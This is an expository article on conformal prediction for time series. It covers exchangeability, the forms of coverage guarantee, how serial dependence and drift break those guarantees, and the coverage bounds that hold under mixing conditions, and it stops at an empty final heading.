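# Conformal prediction for time series: the failure of exchangeability and the adequacy of long-run coverage

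## What does conformal prediction promise, and what does it assume?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a model's forecasts are. If a model forecasts that a megawatt-hour of electricity will cost 80 dollars tomorrow, conformal prediction puts a set of values around that number, say 62 to 98 dollars, and guarantees that the set contains the true price with a probability the user chose in advance. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the method from the late 1990s onwards. Much of its appeal is that it requires only weak conditions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that the guarantee holds for any sample size and any predictive model, even one that fits the data extremely poorly. The guarantee is also distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every distribution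 in a very broad class, without assuming a bell curve or any other parametric model.

The probability guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in every order. Time series generally violate this assumption, as Wang and Girolimetto (2026) note in *conformalForecast*, which presents a software package for forecasters. Some researchers instead assume that the dependence between past and future fades with time, and obtain an approximate version of the guarantee. Others assume nothing about the data and control only the fraction of outcomes that the prediction sets contain over a long run. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe this second kind of result as a weaker guarantee, and Wang and Girolimetto call it "long-run validity". How much weaker it is depends on what the original theory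 guarantees, which is more than its one-line statement suggests.

### From errors to prediction sets

Conformal prediction uses a score that is higher the worse a candidate outcome fits the model's forecast. The simplest score is the absolute forecast error. If errors are larger in some conditions, a forecaster can divide the absolute error by an estimate of its local spread, which makes the prediction sets wider where the data are noisier. In classification, where the outcome is a label, the score can be the negative of the model's estimated probability for that label.

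Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, turns scores into prediction sets. The user picks a target miss rate α, for example 0.1 for 90% coverage, then follows these steps.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data, and fix the score function.
2. Compute the scores of n further data points, the calibration set, which played no part in the fitting.
3. Sort these n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number.
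4. For each new case, return all the candidate outcomes whose score does not exceed q.

When the score is the absolute error, the prediction set is the interval from the forecast minus q to the forecast plus q. If n = 99 and α = 0.1, then k = 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold q is the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration errors. If that error is 18 dollars and the forecast is 80 dollars, the interval runs from 62 to 98 dollars.

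The factor is n + 1 instead of n because it counts the new point along with the n calibration scores. With 100 scores, a 90% set uses the 91st smallest as its threshold, one place higher than the ordinary 90% quantile. With eight or fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so by convention the set includes every possible outcome and carries no information.

### Why the guarantee holds

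Adding the new point's score, computed with its true outcome, to the 99 calibration scores gives 100 scores. If the data are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, because reordering the data does not change their joint distribution.

If the new score has rank 90 or lower among the hundred, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score and the set contains the outcome. If it has rank 91 or higher, at least 90 calibration scores lie below it and the set excludes the outcome. The probability of coverage is therefore exactly 90/100. In general it is k/(n + 1), which lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). When scores can tie, the lower bound still holds, but the sets may cover more often than intended.

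The argument uses exchangeability only once, to claim that all ranks are equally likely. The rest is counting, which works for any list of distinct numbers. Barber and Tibshirani describe the same step differently. Suppose we see all n + 1 data points in an unordered "bag", without being told which one is new. Under exchangeability, the new point is equally likely to be any of them.

The calibration points and the new point must together be exchangeable, given the data used to fit the model. This holds if the entire dataset is exchangeable, or if the fitting data are independent of the rest. An analyst can easily break the requirement by accident, even with well-behaved data. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an analyst who has two fitted models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. Because this choice favours the calibration points over the new one, their scores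 may be too small by comparison, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Full conformal prediction avoids the split by refitting the model for every candidate outcome, each time adding the candidate to the data as if it were the true outcome. The rank argument then also requires that the score not depend on the order of the data used to fit the model. A fitting rule that gives more weight to recent observations violates this condition.

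The proof does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has large calibration errors, which raise the threshold and widen the prediction sets, so its sets cover the true value as often as the narrow sets around a good model.

### Exchangeable is weaker than independent

Data that are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) are exchangeable, but exchangeable data may be dependent. For example, if you deal out a shuffled deck of cards numbered 1 to 100, every order is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable. The cards are still dependent, because each one dealt changes the odds for the next.

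Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, which limits how its values can depend on each other. For example, suppose we draw a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases and toss it repeatedly. The tosses are dependent, because early heads are evidence that the coin favours heads, but they are independent once the bias is known. Their order carries no information. Toss 1 is as strongly correlated with toss 1,000 as with toss 2, unlike in a series where neighbouring values resemble each other most.

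The theorem does not hold for finite sequences, such as cards dealt from a deck. A high card makes the next card more likely to be low, and no mixture of i.i.d. sequences can produce this negative correlation. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that a short stretch of a much longer exchangeable sequence is still approximately a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

### Four meanings of coverage

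The probability in the guarantee is an average over everything random in the set-up, including the calibration data. A user who has already collected the data may care about a different average, and researchers distinguish several.

| Kind of coverage | What is held fixed | What it averages over | What conformal prediction delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | nothing | past data and the new point | at least 1 − α, for exchangeable data |
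| Training-conditional | the past data actually seen | the new point | close to 1 − α for i.i.d. data and large n (split version) |
| Feature-conditional | the features of the new point | past data and the new outcome | no useful guarantee for continuous features without further assumptions |
| Long-run | one realised sequence | the rounds of that sequence | at least 1 − α in the limit, for exchangeable data, if every point joins the calibration set |

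Features here are the things, such as the temperature or the hour of the day, that the forecaster knows about the new case before observing its outcome.

When the data are i.i.d. and the scores have a continuous distribution, training-conditional coverage exactly follows a Beta distribution. Let F be the distribution function of the scores. Once the threshold q is fixed, the probability that the next score does not exceed it is F(q). Applying F to the calibration scores turns them into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so F(q) is distributed like the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers, which is Beta(k, n + 1 − k). In the example this is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.03. One user with 99 calibration points may therefore have a threshold that covers 87% of future outcomes, while another may have one that covers 93%, and neither can tell from the calibration scores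 alone. With 999 points the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01.

The same calculation bounds the typical error when forecasts arrive one after another. At round t, with t − 1 past scores available, the expected absolute gap between training-conditional coverage and 1 − α is at most

1/(2√(t + 1)) + 1/t.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) state this bound for i.i.d. data with continuous scores in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. The first term is the largest standard deviation that the Beta distribution can have at round t for any α. The second term accounts for the rounding of k. The bound is about 0.06 at round 100 and about 0.005 at round 10,000. For α = 0.1, the actual standard deviation at round 100 is only half the bound, but it shrinks at the same rate, like one over the square root of the number of past scores. The sum of the errors over T rounds grows no faster than a multiple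 of √T.

Exchangeability alone does not guarantee training-conditional coverage. Suppose the scores are the 100 shuffled cards, and 99 of them are used for calibration. Marginal coverage is exactly 90%. But the 99 calibration cards determine the last one, so the probability of coverage given those cards is 1 for nine shuffles in ten and 0 for the rest. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore prove their result on training-conditional coverage only for i.i.d. data.

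Most people would want feature-conditional coverage if they could have it, since it would rule out sets that cover too often on calm days and too rarely on turbulent ones. With continuous features, no method can guarantee it for all distributions and still give informative sets, even when the data are i.i.d. Given any distribution, feature value x and outcome y, we can alter the distribution slightly so that it produces exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise behaves as before. Under the altered distribution the outcome at x is always y, so a method with feature-conditional coverage must include y in its set at x with probability at least 1 − α. But when ε is tiny, a sample of n points will almost certainly contain no trace of the alteration, so the method must include y just as often under the original distribution. Since y was arbitrary, for real-valued outcomes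 the set at x must have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α.

This is no better than ignoring the data and returning every possible outcome with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. A forecaster can get a coarser guarantee by sorting cases into a fixed, finite number of groups, say by hour of the day, and computing a separate threshold for each. Under exchangeability, this gives coverage of at least 1 − α within every group, but each group has a smaller calibration set.

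Long-run coverage counts hits on the one sequence that occurred and, unlike the other three kinds of coverage, involves no probability. Wang and Girolimetto point out that neither marginal nor long-run coverage implies conditional coverage at each forecast or correct coverage in every local window.

### Independent misses

Marginal coverage in every round also does not imply long-run coverage. Suppose a method makes one random choice at the start, so that it covers in every round with probability 0.9 and misses in every round with probability 0.1. Each set has marginal coverage of exactly 90%, but the long-run coverage is either 100% or zero. A further argument is needed to link the probability in each round to the frequency over many rounds. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) uses a law of large numbers, which lets one conclude that a high proportion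 of high-probability predictions will be correct.

In the online setting, each new point joins the calibration set as soon as its outcome is known. Vovk proved in 2002 that if the data are exchangeable, the misses in this setting are independent, even though the sets at rounds 500 and 501, for example, use almost the same data. This independence is enough for the ordinary law of large numbers to apply to the misses.

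The p-value at round t is the share of the first t scores, including the newest, that are at least as large as the newest. The set misses exactly when this share is α or less. The p-value depends on which of the first t points came last, but if the score ignores the order of the data, later p-values depend on those points only through their unordered bag. Someone who knew this bag and everything that happened after round t would know all later hits and misses, yet by exchangeability each point in the bag would still be equally likely to have come last. The later hits and misses therefore give no information about the p-value at round t. The same argument applies to every round, so hits and misses are independent across rounds.

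The p-value at round t can only be a multiple of 1/t, so the probability of a miss is α rounded down to such a multiple. With α = 0.1, it is zero for the first nine rounds. Randomised tie-breaking removes this rounding. *Conformal Prediction* (Zeni, Fontana and Vantini, 2020) describes a version in which scores equal to the newest one count only with a random weight between 0 and 1. Because the newest score always equals itself, the randomisation has an effect even when no two points tie, and it spreads the p-value evenly between 0 and 1. The misses are then independent events, each with probability exactly α.

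Long-run coverage follows at once from the law of large numbers, and with it a good deal more. Over 1,000 rounds with α = 0.1, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 9.5, so in about 95% of cases the realised coverage lies between 88% and 92%. The misses do not cluster beyond what chance produces: five particular rounds in a row all miss with probability one in 100,000. The record of past hits and misses is useless for predicting the next one. (The past data themselves may still be informative, which is why training-conditional coverage can differ from 90% in a given round even though the misses are independent.)

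The result depends on updating the threshold. If a forecaster computes one threshold from 99 points and never changes it, all later prediction sets share its sampling error. For i.i.d. data, the long-run coverage is then the training-conditional coverage of that threshold, which may well be 87%, and further rounds will not bring it to 90%.

In the original theory, exchangeability implies that misses are independent with known probability, and the long-run coverage follows from that. But long-run coverage alone does not guarantee independent misses. For example, if a sequence of 900 hits followed by 100 misses repeats forever, its long-run coverage is 90%, yet anyone who has watched one full cycle can predict which sets will fail.

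## Why does serial dependence break the guarantee?

The rank argument requires the newest score to be equally likely to hold any rank, which is often not true in a time series. Prices and temperatures resemble their recent past, so if the last few values were high, the newest one probably ranks high too. Besides this dependence between neighbouring values, there are two other causes of failure. The distribution of the data can change over time, even if the values are independent, and a model that forecasts from recent observations can produce non-exchangeable scores from exchangeable data.

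### Dependence, drift and memory

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates dependence with daily temperatures, where hot days tend to follow hot days. Suppose the calibration data come from a long mild spell. The errors are small, so the threshold is low and the intervals are narrow. Suppose also that the first forecast comes just after a sudden heat spike. The next day is probably hot too, the model predicts too low a temperature, and the interval misses the actual one.

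This shows that coverage can be poor given a particular past. It does not show that marginal coverage is poor, because the same climate also produces calm days after turbulent calibration periods, when the interval is wider than necessary. Whether the overcoverage in those cases offsets the undercoverage in others depends on the process.

A change in the distribution breaks the guarantee even when the errors are independent. Stocker and colleagues describe a website whose daily traffic permanently triples after it features in a viral video. Errors from before the video are no use for predicting the size of errors after it. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the calibration set is large and the target is 90%, coverage drops to about 59% when the standard deviation of the errors doubles and rises to 99.9% when it halves. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal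 Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that, without further assumptions, a forecaster cannot know in advance whether coverage will fall or rise. They also ran conformal prediction on Australian electricity usage records, and its coverage fell far below the 90% target for a substantial stretch of time.

Drift is hard to tell from dependence in practice, because a few months of data may look the same under either. Stock returns alternate between calm and volatile periods, and Stocker and colleagues attribute the resulting misses to a changing distribution of errors. But the standard models of this behaviour can be stationary, meaning that the joint distribution of any stretch of the series does not depend on when the stretch starts. In that case, only the distribution given the recent past changes, and dependence causes the misses.

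The third cause is a forecasting model that takes recent observations as inputs, as an autoregressive model does when it predicts today's price partly from yesterday's. Barber and Pananjady (2025) note in *Predictive inference for time series* that the scores of such a model are not exchangeable even if the data are. A fitting rule that favours recent data does not by itself break the guarantee of split conformal prediction, as long as the fitting data are independent of the rest.

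Suppose a series has 100 ordinary values and one huge outlier, which is equally likely to be in any position. The data are exchangeable. If each value is forecast using the one before it, and the score is the absolute error, there are 100 scores. An outlier in the middle of the series makes two scores large, one when it arrives and one when the series returns to normal. An outlier in the last position makes only the newest score large. The newest score is therefore the largest if the outlier comes last, and in half of the cases in which it comes second to last. The probability of this is 1.5/101, or about 1.5%, whereas exchangeable scores would give 1%. The loss of coverage is small here, and Barber and Pananjady prove that for exchangeable data, a model that looks back one step loses at most one percentage point of coverage with this many scores.

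### A random walk

Strong dependence does much more harm. Suppose a forecaster uses the value itself as the score, so that the prediction set contains everything up to the threshold. With n = 99 and α = 0.01, the required rank is 0.99 × 100 = 99, so the threshold is the largest past value. The set misses the new value exactly when that value is higher than all 99 before it, which has probability 1/100 for exchangeable data without ties.

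Now let the values be the positions of a random walk, where each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. The steps come from a continuous distribution symmetric around zero. The 100 positions are joined by 99 steps, and we want the probability that the last position is the highest.

Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, find the probability of a miss by reversing time. Read backwards from its last position, the walk takes the same steps in the opposite order and with opposite signs. Because the steps are independent and symmetric, the reversed path is also a random walk. The last position is the highest exactly when this reversed walk stays below its starting point throughout. The probability of a miss is therefore q(99), where q(m) is the probability that a walk stays below its starting point for m steps.

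The same trick yields q itself. A walk of m steps has exactly one highest position. If it reaches this position after j steps, then the path backwards from there stays below it for j steps, and the path onwards stays below it for m − j steps. The two paths share no steps, so they are independent, and as Majumdar (2009), in *Universal First-passage Properties of Discrete-time Random Walks and Lévy Flights*, shows, the probability of this is q(j)q(m − j). The highest position must be somewhere, so these probabilities sum to one:

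q(0)q(m) + q(1)q(m − 1) + … + q(m)q(0) = 1.

Starting from q(0) = 1, the equation gives q(1) = 1/2, then q(2) = 3/8 and q(3) = 5/16. The general solution is

q(m) = C(2m, m)/4^m ≈ 1/√(πm),

where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose m items out of 2m. This is a case of a theorem by the mathematician Erik Sparre Andersen. For m = 99 it gives C(198, 99)/4^99, or about 5.7%. A set that should miss once in a hundred times misses more than five times as often. The result does not depend on the size of the steps or the shape of their distribution, and it holds even if their variance is infinite.

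More data do not help. With 999 past values and α = 0.001, the threshold is again the largest past value, and the walk exceeds it with probability 1.8%, eighteen times the target. If α stays fixed while the number of past values grows, the miss rate settles at the wrong level. The set misses when no more than a share α or so of the past lies above the new value. After reversal, this is the event that a walk spends no more than that share of its time above its starting point. For walks whose steps have finite variance, Paul Lévy's arcsine law, which Majumdar also discusses, gives the limiting probability as

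(2/π) arcsin √α.

For α = 0.1 this is about 20%, so a nominal 90% set covers only about 80% of the time, no matter how long the record is. This happens because random walks spend long periods on one side of their starting point, which makes extreme ranks much more common than middle ones.

The misses also cluster. Just after a miss in the example with α = 0.01, the walk is at its highest point so far, and the threshold rises to that point. The next step is as likely to go up as down, so the next set misses with probability 1/2. With exchangeable data, that probability would still be at most 1%, because past misses would not help predict the next one.

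The forecaster in this example has chosen a poor score. If she predicts that each position will equal the previous one and uses the absolute error as the score, the scores are the sizes of the steps. These are i.i.d., so the original guarantee holds exactly. A model with memory can restore exchangeability as well as break it, because the rank argument requires only the scores to be exchangeable. A good forecasting model removes much of the dependence in the data before the scores are computed, but it rarely removes all of it. A forecaster who trusts a model to remove it all is making the kind of assumption about the process that conformal prediction was meant to avoid.

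### Dependence that ends after a few steps

Barber and Pananjady simulated a milder case, in which only nearby errors are dependent. Each outcome is a known function of its features plus noise. The noise is a moving average of order t, meaning that its value at each step is the sum of the current shock and the previous t shocks. The shocks are independent standard Gaussian variables. Neighbouring errors share t of their t + 1 shocks, so they are almost equal when t is large, while errors more than t steps apart share none and are independent. The forecaster knows the true function, so any loss of coverage can only come from dependence in the noise. The score is the absolute error, and the target coverage is 90%.

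When t, the order of the average, is 0, the errors are i.i.d. and coverage is as promised. For every larger t tested, coverage fell below 90%. The loss grew with t and shrank with n, and appeared to be proportional to t/n. Each coverage estimate averages a million trials, so its random error is only about 0.03 percentage points and even small losses are visible.

That pattern is plausible because only the last t of the n calibration errors share any shocks with the new one. As n grows, those t errors become a negligible part of the calibration set. But in a random walk, no shock drops out of the sum. Barber and Pananjady prove a bound on the loss that accounts for the simulation, but the bound is useful only when dependence fades with time.

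Short-range dependence can do more harm to the jackknife, a relative of split conformal prediction that sets no data aside for calibration. The jackknife refits the model once for each past point, leaving that point out, and takes the threshold from the errors on the left-out points. *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 200 observations of a vector-valued moving average of order 1. The model predicted the next vector by averaging the vectors that had followed the two past vectors most similar to the current one. Over 1,000 trials with a 90% target, the coverage of split conformal prediction stayed close to 90%, but that of the jackknife could fall far short, especially when the vectors had many dimensions.

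This happens because a left-out point has neighbours in time on both sides. In high dimensions, the two vectors most similar to it are nearly always the ones just before and just after it, since these share a shock with it. The outcomes that followed them help predict the missing one, so the error is small. The newest point has a neighbour on only one side, so the forecaster must use an unrelated vector as the second match. The variances imply that the squared error of a real forecast is about twice that of a left-out point. In high dimensions, errors vary little around their typical size, so nearly all real forecast errors exceed the threshold. Jiang and colleagues repair the method by also leaving out a window of observations after each point. Their experiment shows that the effect of dependence cannot be determined from the series alone, because the same mild dependence that hardly affects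 one method can ruin another.

### No guarantee for every process

Could a cleverer method guarantee coverage at each step for every possible process? It could, but its sets would be useless.

Suppose a method guarantees that, at every round and for every process, its set contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − α. For any past y₁, …, y_{t−1} and any possible next outcome y, there is a degenerate process that produces exactly this sequence with probability one, and the guarantee must hold for it too. Since the data from this process are not random, any randomness comes from the method itself. The method must therefore include y in its set with probability at least 1 − α after seeing this past.

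But the method builds its set before y is known, and we could have picked any other outcome to follow the same past. So the same set must include every possible outcome with probability at least 1 − α. A method that makes no random choices includes an outcome either always or never, so it must return the whole outcome space each time. A randomised method can return a slightly smaller set on average, by returning the whole space with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. If prices lie between 0 and 200 dollars and the target is 90%, the average length of the set is at least 180 dollars. If outcomes have no upper limit, the average length is infinite.

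The conclusion resembles the impossibility of feature-conditional coverage, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) also establishes, but the argument is simpler. With i.i.d. data, the problematic case has to be rare enough for the sample to miss it, a restriction that no longer applies when any process is allowed.

Excluding fixed sequences from the theory, on the grounds that nobody forecasts them, does not solve the problem. Consider random processes whose values are independent, each spread evenly over an interval one cent wide, where the interval may jump anywhere between 0 and 200 dollars from one round to the next. These processes have no serial dependence, but the next interval cannot be predicted from past values. A valid method must therefore cover, on average, at least 90% of every one-cent interval in the range, so its average length is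 again at least 180 dollars. Barber and colleagues make the point more generally: if the new point comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the past, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

The argument above does not apply under exchangeability, which excludes nearly all of these processes. A fixed sequence is exchangeable only if it is constant, and then the past reveals the next outcome. A forecaster who cannot assume exchangeability must either restrict the processes in another way, such as by assuming that dependence fades, or allow any process and accept a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that without distributional assumptions, the best one can generally hope for is that a large fraction of the sets contain their outcomes. The argument does not rule this out, because it concerns a single round, and a forecaster who has just missed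 can still widen the next set.

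## Can stationarity and mixing take the place of exchangeability?

Stationarity, the most familiar restriction on a time series, gives the newest score the same distribution as every calibration score. This is not enough for the rank argument, which depends on how the newest score compares with the others, and therefore on their joint distribution. In a stationary series, that comparison can have the same result almost every time.

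### A sawtooth

Suppose a series climbs by one at each step from 0 to 999, drops back to 0 and climbs again. Its starting value is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 values. The series is stationary because at any time it is equally likely to be at any point of the climb. As in the random-walk example, the score is the value itself, n = 99 and α = 0.01, so the set misses exactly when the new value is higher than all 99 calibration values.

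This happens whenever the 100 values include no drop, which is the case for every starting value from 0 to 900. The probability of a miss is therefore 901/1,000, or 90.1%, instead of 1%.

Calibrating on a full cycle would fix the problem for this sawtooth, but the same amount of data would be too little for a sawtooth with a longer period. If the period is longer than n, the new value is the highest so far with probability 1 − n/period. So for every n there is a stationary series on which the method almost always fails. The sawtooth is also ergodic, meaning that averages along one long path converge to averages over the whole distribution. Ergodicity ensures that the calibration scores will eventually represent the distribution of the next score, but it doesn't limit how long this takes.

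### β-mixing

In the sawtooth, a single value determines all later values. Mixing conditions exclude this by requiring events far apart in time to be nearly independent. The most important condition here is β-mixing, which is defined using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) measures how strongly the part of a series after a gap of τ observations depends on the part before it. It is the total variation distance between the distribution of the series with τ consecutive observations deleted and the distribution it would have if the part after the gap came from an independent copy of the process. The gap is placed where this distance is largest. The coefficient is 0 if the past and the future are independent across the gap, and close to 1 if the past almost determines the future.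 A series is β-mixing if β(τ) shrinks to zero as τ grows.

For independent data, β(0) is zero. In a moving average of order 10, values more than ten steps apart share no shocks, so β(τ) is zero from τ = 10 onwards. In the sawtooth, β(τ) is 0.999 at every gap. The models that statisticians fit most often fall between these extremes. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2024) lists hidden Markov models, autoregressive moving averages and GARCH models of changing volatility as β-mixing under standard conditions. For many Markov chains, where the next value depends on the past only through the present one, β(τ) shrinks at least as fast as a constant times ρ^τ for some ρ below 1.

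Some theorems use a weaker condition, strong mixing. It compares the probability that two events both happen, one before the gap and one after, with the product of their separate probabilities. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021) point out in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* that the resulting coefficient is never larger than β(τ), so every β-mixing series is also strongly mixing.

A forecaster who assumes either kind of mixing instead of exchangeability is making a different assumption, not a weaker one. For example, the tosses of a coin drawn at random from the bag of biased coins are exchangeable but not mixing, because early tosses help to predict later ones no matter how long the gap between them.

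### Moving blocks instead of points

The original proof compares the data with all their reorderings, most of which destroy the dependence between neighbours. *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) uses only reorderings that preserve this dependence. It cuts the series into blocks of consecutive observations and shifts the blocks round in a circle. For example, twelve observations in blocks of three have four arrangements, which begin with observation 1, 4, 7 or 10. Every observation keeps its neighbours, except at the seam where observation 12 meets observation 1.

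The method then works like full conformal prediction. The forecaster adds a candidate outcome to the series and scores each arrangement by the model's error at the end of the rearranged series. The candidate enters the prediction set if more than a fraction α of the arrangements score at least as high as the original order. For a forecast several steps ahead, the score combines the errors over the last block, so the set covers all the steps jointly.

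The shifts form a group: performing two in succession gives another shift in the collection, and each shift can be undone by a shift in the collection. The list of scores is therefore the same whichever arrangement we start from, and it replaces the unordered bag in the original proof. Coverage is at least 1 − α if shifting leaves the distribution of the series unchanged, which is a weaker condition than exchangeability. A sawtooth with a period of exactly 100, observed for 100 steps, satisfies this condition for every shift, and its newest value is the highest with probability 1/100, as the theory requires. But most series fail the condition, because their last value does not lead back to their first.

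For stationary series in general, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove approximate coverage under two conditions. The distribution of scores across the shifted series must be close to the true distribution of the score, which strong mixing ensures if its coefficients have a finite sum over all gaps. The model's errors must also be close to those of the true model. This second condition removes a main attraction of conformal prediction, that the guarantee holds even for a bad model. *Conformal prediction for time series* (2020) also relies on the model's accuracy, because its bound on the loss of coverage includes a term for the model's estimation error. For strongly mixing errors, the rest of the bound shrinks like (log n)^(2/3)/n^(1/3), which before constants is still about 36 percentage points at n = 999.

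Actual coverage can be much better. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated a regression with 100 features and only 100 or 200 observations, in which each error was a multiple of the previous one plus fresh noise. Coverage stayed very close to the 90% target across a wide range of correlations between neighbouring errors, and dropped only when the correlation was very high. They used blocks of one observation and a fitting rule that ignores the order of the data, so the shifted scores are the errors at each time and the procedure is the same as ordinary full conformal prediction. The simulation is therefore evidence that the original method can withstand a good deal of dependence without treating time specially.

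### Keeping the method and changing the proof

Oliveira and colleagues proved that split conformal prediction approximately keeps its guarantee for stationary β-mixing series, with the algorithm unchanged and no condition on the model's quality.

The first condition is concentration. For a level chosen using only the training data, the share of calibration scores below that level is within ε of its true probability, with probability at least 1 − δ. The threshold is therefore unlikely to be much too low. The second condition is decoupling, which means that the new point is far enough from the training data for its score to behave almost like a fresh draw. Coverage is then at least 1 − α − ε − δ, minus the β-mixing coefficient for the distance between the training data and the new point.

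To establish concentration, Oliveira and colleagues divide the calibration period into blocks of length τ and consider every other block. Neighbouring blocks in this selection have a gap of τ between them, so a proof can treat them as independent at a cost of about β(τ) per block. The n dependent scores are then worth roughly n/τ independent ones, and an average of n/τ independent quantities has a typical error of order √(τ/n). Barber and Pananjady summarise the resulting loss of coverage, up to logarithmic factors, as

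√(τ/n) + 2β(τ),

for whichever gap τ makes this smallest. The forecaster does not have to choose a block length, because the blocks exist only in the proof.

A similar rate holds for Markov chains that do not start in their stationary distribution. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2024) bounds the loss of coverage by a multiple of √(t_mix ln(n)/n). Here t_mix is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain is within total variation distance 1/4 of its stationary distribution from any starting point. Zheng and Proutiere also propose keeping only one in every K calibration points, so that those points are nearly independent. With a suitable K, this reduces their bound to the order of t_mix/(n ln n), with little increase in the size of the sets.

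Simulations by Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the square root is too pessimistic. They generated series in which each value is λ times the previous one plus Gaussian noise, and made forecasts from the last 11 values with three machine-learning models. With 500 calibration points and a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99. It fell sharply only from λ = 0.999, where the series is hard to tell from a random walk. They also tested minute-by-minute data on the euro, Brent crude and the S&P 500, and coverage over the whole of 2021 was above 89.5% for each. In that test they recalibrated on the latest 500 points at every step, so slow drift could do little to reduce coverage.

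The bound is loose even for independent data. With 999 independent calibration points, the concentration argument allows a coverage loss of about 6 percentage points, whereas the rank argument proves that there is none. Training-conditional coverage varies between samples by an amount of order 1/√n, but these deviations largely cancel in marginal coverage. The concentration argument does not use this cancellation because it requires the threshold to be accurate in almost every sample.

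Oliveira and colleagues also use the concentration argument to prove that, with high probability, the realised coverage over a long test window is close to 1 − α, which marginal coverage does not guarantee. An error of order 1/√n is unavoidable for this guarantee because a single threshold applies to the entire window.

### Swapping two stretches of a series

Barber and Pananjady removed the square root for marginal coverage. Consider a stationary series and a score function that comes from separate data. Let L be the model's memory, the number of past observations that it uses for each forecast. Coverage is then at least 1 − α minus a loss of at most

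τ/(n − L + 1) + L/(n − L + 1) + 2β(τ),

again for whichever gap τ makes this smallest.

Their proof directly measures how far a series is from exchangeable. For example, with ten scores in order and a gap of two, deleting the fifth and sixth leaves scores 1 to 4 followed by scores 7 to 10. Swapping these two stretches gives a second list, with scores 7 to 10 followed by scores 1 to 4. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two lists. In general, each position k has its own coefficient, which compares a shortened list ending with the newest score to a rearranged list ending with the k-th. The bound uses the average of these coefficients over all k.

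If the data are exchangeable and the model has no memory, every switch coefficient is zero, including in the example of the coin from the bag. If the series is stationary and β-mixing, the coefficients are at most 2β(τ). Both lists consist of two stretches of the same lengths, and stationarity gives corresponding stretches the same distribution. If the stretches within each list were independent, the two lists would therefore have the same distribution. Each list is within β(τ) of that case, so the lists are within 2β(τ) of each other. The original theory and the mixing theory are therefore special cases of one result.

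The rest of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the errors are a moving average of order 10, the model has no memory, n = 999 and α = 0.1. There are 1,000 scores, including the new one, and the set covers the outcome exactly when at least 100 of the other scores are higher than the new one.

1. Delete a block of ten scores. If at least 100 of the remaining scores are higher than the new one, the set certainly covers the outcome.
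2. Replace this shortened list with the rearranged list, which ends with the k-th score. The probability that at least 100 scores are higher than the last entry changes by no more than the switch coefficient, which is zero here because dependence ends after ten steps.
3. The k-th score passes this test whenever at least 110 of the full 1,000 scores are higher than it, since the rearranged list lacks only ten of them.
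4. Average over all k. In any list of 1,000 distinct numbers, exactly 890 have at least 110 others above them, so the probability of coverage is at least 89%.

The loss is therefore at most one percentage point, whereas the older rate gives √(10/999), or about 10 points, ignoring constants. Deleting ten scores out of 1,000 can change a rank by at most ten places, so the proof does not require the threshold to be accurate.

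The bound on the coverage loss is larger when the model uses the previous L observations, because each score then depends on L + 1 consecutive observations. To leave a gap of τ between the observations that two stretches of scores depend on, the proof must delete τ + L scores. For a model that uses the previous ten observations, the bound in the example rises from 1 percentage point to 20/990, or about 2 percentage points.

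Dependence usually fades gradually. Suppose β(τ) = 0.9^τ. A longer gap lowers the mixing term but requires more deletions. At n = 999, the bound is smallest with a gap of 51, where deletions add 5.1 points and mixing adds 0.9, for a total of about 6. The table shows the bounds for a model without memory, in percentage points.

| Calibration points | Moving average of order 10: Barber and Pananjady | Moving average of order 10: older rate, before constants | β(τ) = 0.9^τ: Barber and Pananjady | β(τ) = 0.9^τ: older rate, before constants |
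|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10 | 32 | 38 | 64 |
| 999 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 9,999 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 8 |

Stocker and colleagues describe the deviations from validity as very mild for stationary, weakly dependent series. The theory supports this when dependence is short-lived compared with the calibration period. With 9,999 calibration points and mixing coefficients β(τ) = 0.9^τ, the theorem guarantees at least 89% coverage for a nominal 90% set. With 99 points, it guarantees only 52%, although actual coverage may be much higher.

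Jiang and colleagues adapted the approach to their leave-a-window-out method. They measure how close a series is to part of a longer one whose distribution does not change under cyclic shifts, an idea also used in the block method. They also require the fitted model to be stable, meaning that its forecasts change little when a window of data is left out.

### Is the bound tight?

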